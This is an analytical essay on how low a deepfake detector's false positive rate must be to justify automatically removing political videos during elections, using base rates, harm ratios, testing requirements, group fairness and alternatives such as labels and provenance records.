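Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Of all the videos a platform screens, automatic removal takes down a share b × d that are fake and a share (1 − b) × f that are genuine. Count the good done by removing one fake as 1, and the harm done by one wrongful removal as k. Removal does more good than harm when b × d is greater than (1 − b) × f × k. Solving for f gives the limit:

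f < b × d / ((1 − b) × k)

If 0.1% of videos are fake (b), the detector catches 80% of them (d), and it must remove at least 10 fakes for each genuine video it removes (k), the false positive rate can be at most 0.0008 / 9.99, or 0.008%. In a million videos, a detector at that limit removes 800 fakes and 80 genuine videos. The next table also assumes an 80% detection rate.

| Base rate | Limit if k = 1 | Limit if k = 10 | Limit if k = 100 |
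|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.008% | 0.0008% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| 6% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

The same condition requires precision, the share of flags that are correct, to exceed k / (k + 1). If a wrongful removal is as bad as a missed fake (k = 1), more than half of the flags must be correct. The threshold rises to about 91% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 100. Meta's overall enforcement precision of 91% to 92% would just about meet the threshold at k = 10, though that figure covers all its rules.

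*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that work as content moderators, uses an equivalent cost model. It adds up false alarms and misses, counting each miss as λ false alarms, so λ is 1/k. No model had the lowest weighted total in every setting. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest when 5% or less of the content was harmful, while a λ of 10 favored models that missed less. A platform that switches from scanning every upload to checking reports may therefore need a different detector as well as a different threshold.

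Meeting the limit shows that removal is better than doing nothing, but the threshold may still be in the wrong place. A detector can have a good average because it catches obvious fakes, yet still remove borderline clips that are probably genuine. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds that a random video is fake are 1 to 999. Removal at k = 10 requires odds of 10 to 1, so a clip's score must be 9,990 times as common among fakes as among genuine videos.

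Solving the formula for the base rate shows how common AI-generated videos must be for automatic removal with today's detectors to break even. At a false positive rate of 12%, a detection rate of 80% and k = 10, they must make up 60% of the screened videos. Tau-Anchor, the best detector in CivicBench, caught 77.9% of fakes at a false positive rate of 5%, and would need a base rate of about 39% with the same k.

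The acceptable error rate is uncertain because nobody knows the base rate precisely. The share of AI images in US campaign material could be between zero and about 9%, which puts the limit for k = 10 between zero and 0.8%. For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision across a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, which raises the base rate among the items checked.

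### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every AI-generated video as one that the platform should remove. Suppose instead that a share s of them are parodies or other harmless material, and that removing one of these is as bad as removing a genuine clip. The limit becomes:

f < b × d × ((1 − s) − s × k) / ((1 − b) × k)

At k = 10, a harmless share of 5% cuts the limit by more than half, from 0.008% to 0.0036%. At 9.1%, the limit reaches zero, so automatic removal would do more harm than good even if the detector never flagged a genuine clip. The real share may well be higher. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, reports that the vast majority of AI-made campaign content its Hungarian member encountered before the country's 2026 election was easy to recognize as AI.

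The formula also counts posts, although harm depends on how many people see them. In the Canadian election data, images that the detector flagged made up 7.9% of image posts on X but drew 0.5% of views. Weighting by views would lower the limit there about seventeenfold. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) accounts for reach in a simulation of human review, ranking each post by its predicted hatefulness times the logarithm of one plus its engagement. A post with a score of 0.5 and 10,000 interactions then ranks above one with a score of 0.9 and 10 interactions. This order is sensible for a review queue but would be a poor rule for automatic removal, because mistakenly removing a genuine clip does the most harm when the clip is viral.

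Hany Farid, the forensics expert who examined the White House window video, has told students that the half-life of an average social media post is under 90 seconds and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over", according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities*. If so, a fake has done its damage before a reviewer finishes, which favors letting software act first. But a genuine clip that the platform holds back for an hour would also lose nearly all its audience. If interest instead halves every 12 hours, a clip held for an hour loses only about 6% of its views. A k of 10 for permanent removal would then become about 0.6 for the hold, and the limit would rise to 0.14%.

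Finally, errors aren't random when an opponent uses framing to choose which genuine clips the platform takes down. A false positive rate measured on unaltered footage therefore underestimates the rate in a contested campaign.

### How much worse is a wrongful removal?

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a ratio of harms, this sets k at 10 or more, and the examples above take their figure from it. Courts in different US states have used other ratios. The comparison is imperfect because losing a post is much milder than criminal punishment. But a wrongful removal also harms everyone who would have seen the post, including, in an election, people deciding how to vote.

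Legal standards of proof imply other values. Most civil cases are decided for the side that is more likely to be right, which corresponds to k = 1 and a precision just above 50%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard with no agreed numerical value.

US law sets especially strict requirements when the state restrains speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must rule promptly. That decision does not bind platforms, but its reasoning applies to them. Automatic removal reverses the burden, because the voter who filmed the candidate at the bus depot meeting would have to prove that the clip is genuine. The Oversight Board warned in *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) that enforcing rules too broadly during an election can suppress criticism of candidates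 and officials.

A fake withdrawal announcement just before a vote is the best case for a k below 1, because a platform can restore a wrongly removed clip, but a voter who stays home because of the fake can't vote later. A deepfake of the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly imitated a news bulletin by the broadcaster RTÉ and claimed that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival would become president automatically. It stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). BOOM reports that on the eve of Bangladesh's 2024 election, deepfakes showed two independent candidates withdrawing. One of them lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, though nobody can tell whether the video changed the result.

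If a fake withdrawal is 20 times as bad as wrongly removing genuine speech for a few hours, k is 0.05. At a base rate of 0.1%, the highest acceptable false positive rate then rises to 1.6%, which some detectors could meet on some material.

Two objections weaken this case. First, some withdrawals are real. Jim Gavin, another candidate in the Irish election, had stopped campaigning earlier that month but was still on the ballot paper, so removing a genuine video of his announcement would have misled voters as badly as the Connolly fake. Second, many false claims of withdrawal don't involve AI. Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking site, describes one AI video of a supposed withdrawal and a larger number of ordinary posts making the same claim about other candidates. A detector would catch only the video, but a phone call to the candidate or the election office could check every claim.

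Detection may not have been the bottleneck in Ireland either. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that his office caught the Connolly video "within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. If so, most of the 12 hours passed after officials knew about the video.

### How much testing would prove it?

By the 3/n rule, a detector would have to pass about 37,500 genuine items without an error to show that its false positive rate is below 0.008%. CivicBench has 2,632 genuine clips, so a detector that passed them all would show only that its rate was below about 0.11%, fourteen times that limit. If the 1,324 source videos are counted instead of the clips, the bound rises to 0.23%. Even Tau-Anchor flagged 6.4% of the clips, or about 170, at its original threshold.

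A test that allows no errors would also reject many good detectors. A detector with a true error rate of 0.004%, half the limit, would make 1.5 errors on average in 37,500 items and would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing one error would require a sample of about 59,000 items, and allowing two would require about 79,000. The vendor would have to repeat the test after each significant update.

Testing the 2% limit for reported posts takes only about 150 genuine items, but they must be reported posts, since official footage is easier to judge. Chandra and colleagues' collection of disputed material contains 1,072 genuine videos, more than enough for this test. The best commercial video model flagged about 21% of them in December 2024.

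A platform could instead test precision, which needs far fewer items. During a campaign, it would let the detector flag videos without removing any, and have people check a random sample of the flags. If about 33 sampled flags in a row were correct, the platform could be 95% confident that fewer than one in eleven of its flags was wrong, as k = 10 requires. The UK Electoral Commission's pilot resembled this trial. According to Ball, only about 7% of its flags led to action, whereas automatic removal would need 91% of flags to be correct.

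### Should the limit hold on average or for every group?

A detector can meet the limit on average while removal does more harm than good for one group. Suppose it flags 0.005% of genuine videos by 95% of speakers and 0.065% of those by the other 5%, who share an accent. The average is 0.008%, which is the limit. But if fakes are equally common in both groups, only about 55% of the flags in the smaller group are correct. At k = 10, the platform would do better by never removing that group's videos automatically. Weighing harms against benefits therefore supports a separate limit for each group, wherever the platform can tell the groups apart.

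Real gaps between groups can be much larger, as in the tests of voice detectors on English accents. *LADDER* (2026) gives another example for detectors of lip-sync fakes. A threshold that flagged 1% of genuine videos in the calibration data flagged 15.2% to 25.7% in one new dataset, depending on compression. In a second test, on multilingual data, the rate ranged from 34.8% to 77.6% across languages. The new recordings differed from the calibration data in more than language, so language probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 1%.

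*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, recommends judging a detector by its average error in the relevant environment where it does worst. Here, an environment is a combination of generator, subject, processing and recording method. One image detector in the review's comparison was right about 79.4% of all images but only 1.4% of those recaptured with another device.

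There are good arguments for using the average error rate rather than the rate for the worst-affected group. A threshold strict enough for the worst-affected group misses more fakes of everyone, including fakes that target that group. Small groups are also hard to test. Testing ten groups with 37,500 genuine items each would take 375,000 items, and a critic can always divide people more finely until some group fails by chance.

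A platform can address the second problem by naming the groups before it tests, for example by language, accent and type of recording, and by not removing anything automatically where it lacks evidence. The first problem can't be solved this way, because someone has to decide whether catching more fakes justifies silencing some speakers far more often than others. I think the stricter limit is right for removal, since people can't easily change their accent or first language, and catching fakes elsewhere doesn't make up for the harm to speakers who face the higher error rate.

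Setting a separate limit for each group can also allow too many errors. If fakes were ten times as common among clips of women candidates, the formula would allow roughly ten times the false positive rate for their genuine speeches. Women politicians are already frequent targets of deepfakes, so they would be harmed by both the fakes and the wrongful removals. Applying the same cap to every group avoids this.

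### Has anyone proposed a number?

No public authority or platform appears to have proposed a maximum false positive rate for removing political speech. The figures in use are mostly conventions for comparing detectors. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, reports how many fakes a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%, because mistakes on authentic media do serious harm in moderation. With an 80% detection rate and k = 10, a 1% rate is low enough only if at least one in nine screened items is AI-generated. At 0.1%, the rate Google's researchers used as an example for SynthID, that minimum falls to about one in 80.

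*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) gives an example in which one document in a thousand is watermarked and the detector has a 0.1% false positive rate. Slightly more than half of the flags are wrong. Removing content on that basis would make sense only if a wrongful removal did less harm than a missed fake.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) recommends that operators set thresholds using their own base rate. In its tests, a single image detector had a precision of 56.5% at a base rate of 1%, while a combination of detectors had 12.8%.

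The commercial tool Incode passed 2.56% of fakes as real. Lin and colleagues praise this rate as minimizing false positives, but it does not measure how often the tool flags genuine content, so it cannot serve as a standard for removal.

### Removal with and without human review

Jia and colleagues argue that a detector's score can be strong enough to move an item up the review queue but far too weak for a public accusation. EFCSN says that no technology reliably detects AI-generated content. The measured error rates support both positions, at least for systems that scan all uploads.

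The main objection to requiring human review is that a reported post may never get it. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes an apparent deepfake, posted by a Facebook user in November 2025, of a Labour councillor in Scotland making an inflammatory remark about refugees. The councillor and another person reported the video and then appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it until one of them appealed to the board. A rule that software may never act alone protects genuine speech only if the platform also employs enough reviewers.

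Suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the fakes they see and wrongly confirm a share r of the genuine clips. The platform then removes a share f × r of all genuine clips, which must stay below 90% of the earlier limit. If the detector scans everything at a 1% false positive rate, r must be below 0.7%, so the reviewers would have to catch more than 99 of every 100 wrong flags. In a queue of reported posts with a base rate of 20%, r could be as high as 15% even if the detector flagged 12% of the genuine posts. Human review can therefore make removal defensible for reported posts, but hardly for a scan of every upload.

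Reviewers are better than chance at recognizing a wrong flag only if they have evidence beyond the score, such as other footage or a call to the organizer. The Electoral Commission's three-hour target leaves time to gather it, because the target is for warning candidates, not for removing the clip.

### Removing only a narrow class of fakes

Meta's general rule is to remove misinformation only when it risks imminent physical harm or interferes with political processes, according to its page on the Scottish case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). The Electoral Commission similarly focuses on fakes that could disrupt the vote itself.

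This position fits the formula well because false claims about who is standing or when to vote do more harm than most fakes, which lowers k, and officials can check them against their own records without a detector. Its weakness is that it would leave up a fabricated racist remark, which can lose a candidate more votes than a false rumor about polling hours. One minority on the Oversight Board would have removed the Scottish video as misinformation, citing the gravity of the harm and the fact that Meta seldom applies AI labels in practice.

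Widening the class to cover such remarks would bring back the problem of proof, because a candidate who really did say something offensive on a voter's phone video could deny it just as the councillor could.

### Labels and reduced reach

Most of the Oversight Board would have preferred a "High Risk AI" label for the Scottish video if misinformation had been the only issue. A minority thought even that label was too restrictive for political speech and favored the milder "AI Info" label. The board ordered the video removed anyway, under Meta's rules against hate speech.

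The Oversight Board considered a fake video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa that drew more than 700,000 views. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, it held that misleading AI output is "not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict freedom of expression".

A label leaves the evidence in public view, so people can argue with it. But Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment suggests that using a strongly worded label instead of removal raises the acceptable error rate only a little. Wrongly flagging the real confession as a deepfake reduced its influence about 30% as much as silencing the incriminating words. Correctly flagging the fake did about 52% as much good as silence would have done. Dividing 52 by 30 gives 1.7, so the limit for such a label would be about 0.014%, compared with 0.008% for removal. The groups were small, and milder wording probably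 does less harm and less good.

EFCSN would label much more widely than Meta does, including satire that people could mistake for real events. It argues that a label doesn't spoil a joke, while Judge Mendez concluded that California's compulsory disclaimer would. Both could be right, because Mendez was considering text large enough to fill the screen, whereas platforms can put a small notice beside the video. EFCSN's proposal also depends on reliable tools for labeling at scale, which EFCSN itself says do not yet exist.

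Reduced reach is harder to contest than a label, because the person who posted the video may never notice it. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a manipulated protest video that Meta's software identified as potential misinformation and showed to fewer people outside the United States. The video joined a queue for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. The software was right in this case, but a genuine video in the same queue would have lost its audience just as quietly. A platform that reduces reach should therefore tell the person who posted the video and count mistaken reductions as it would count wrongful removals.

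### Proof of origin

WITNESS argues that platforms need better records of where media came from, including Content Credentials, because labeling or detecting single items is not enough. WITNESS (2026) reports that about a third of the cases its rapid response experts analyzed involved authentic media falsely called AI-generated. A signed record from a camera could settle many such disputes in the speaker's favor. The Oversight Board wants Meta to attach these records to the output of its own AI tools and to display them wherever they exist.

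EFCSN supports the standard but finds that it does not yet produce reliable labels. One difficulty is that a signal may not survive the cropping, compression and reposting that a file is likely to undergo. Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the chance that a checker can still read it after those changes. Even a record that survives perfectly proves only the file's history, so a valid signature can't show that a scene was not staged.

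Checking a file for several companies' watermarks also raises the chance of a false flag. If four independent checks each wrongly flag 0.1% of genuine files, together they wrongly flag about 0.4%.

Proof of origin is most useful for clearing genuine content. A platform could exempt any video with a valid camera record from automatic removal, which would cut wrongful removals in proportion to the share of genuine videos that have one. Cutting a 12% false positive rate to 0.008% this way would require 99.93% of genuine videos to have such a record. The rest would disproportionately be videos from people with old phones and copies whose records an app had stripped, like the clip from the bus depot meeting.
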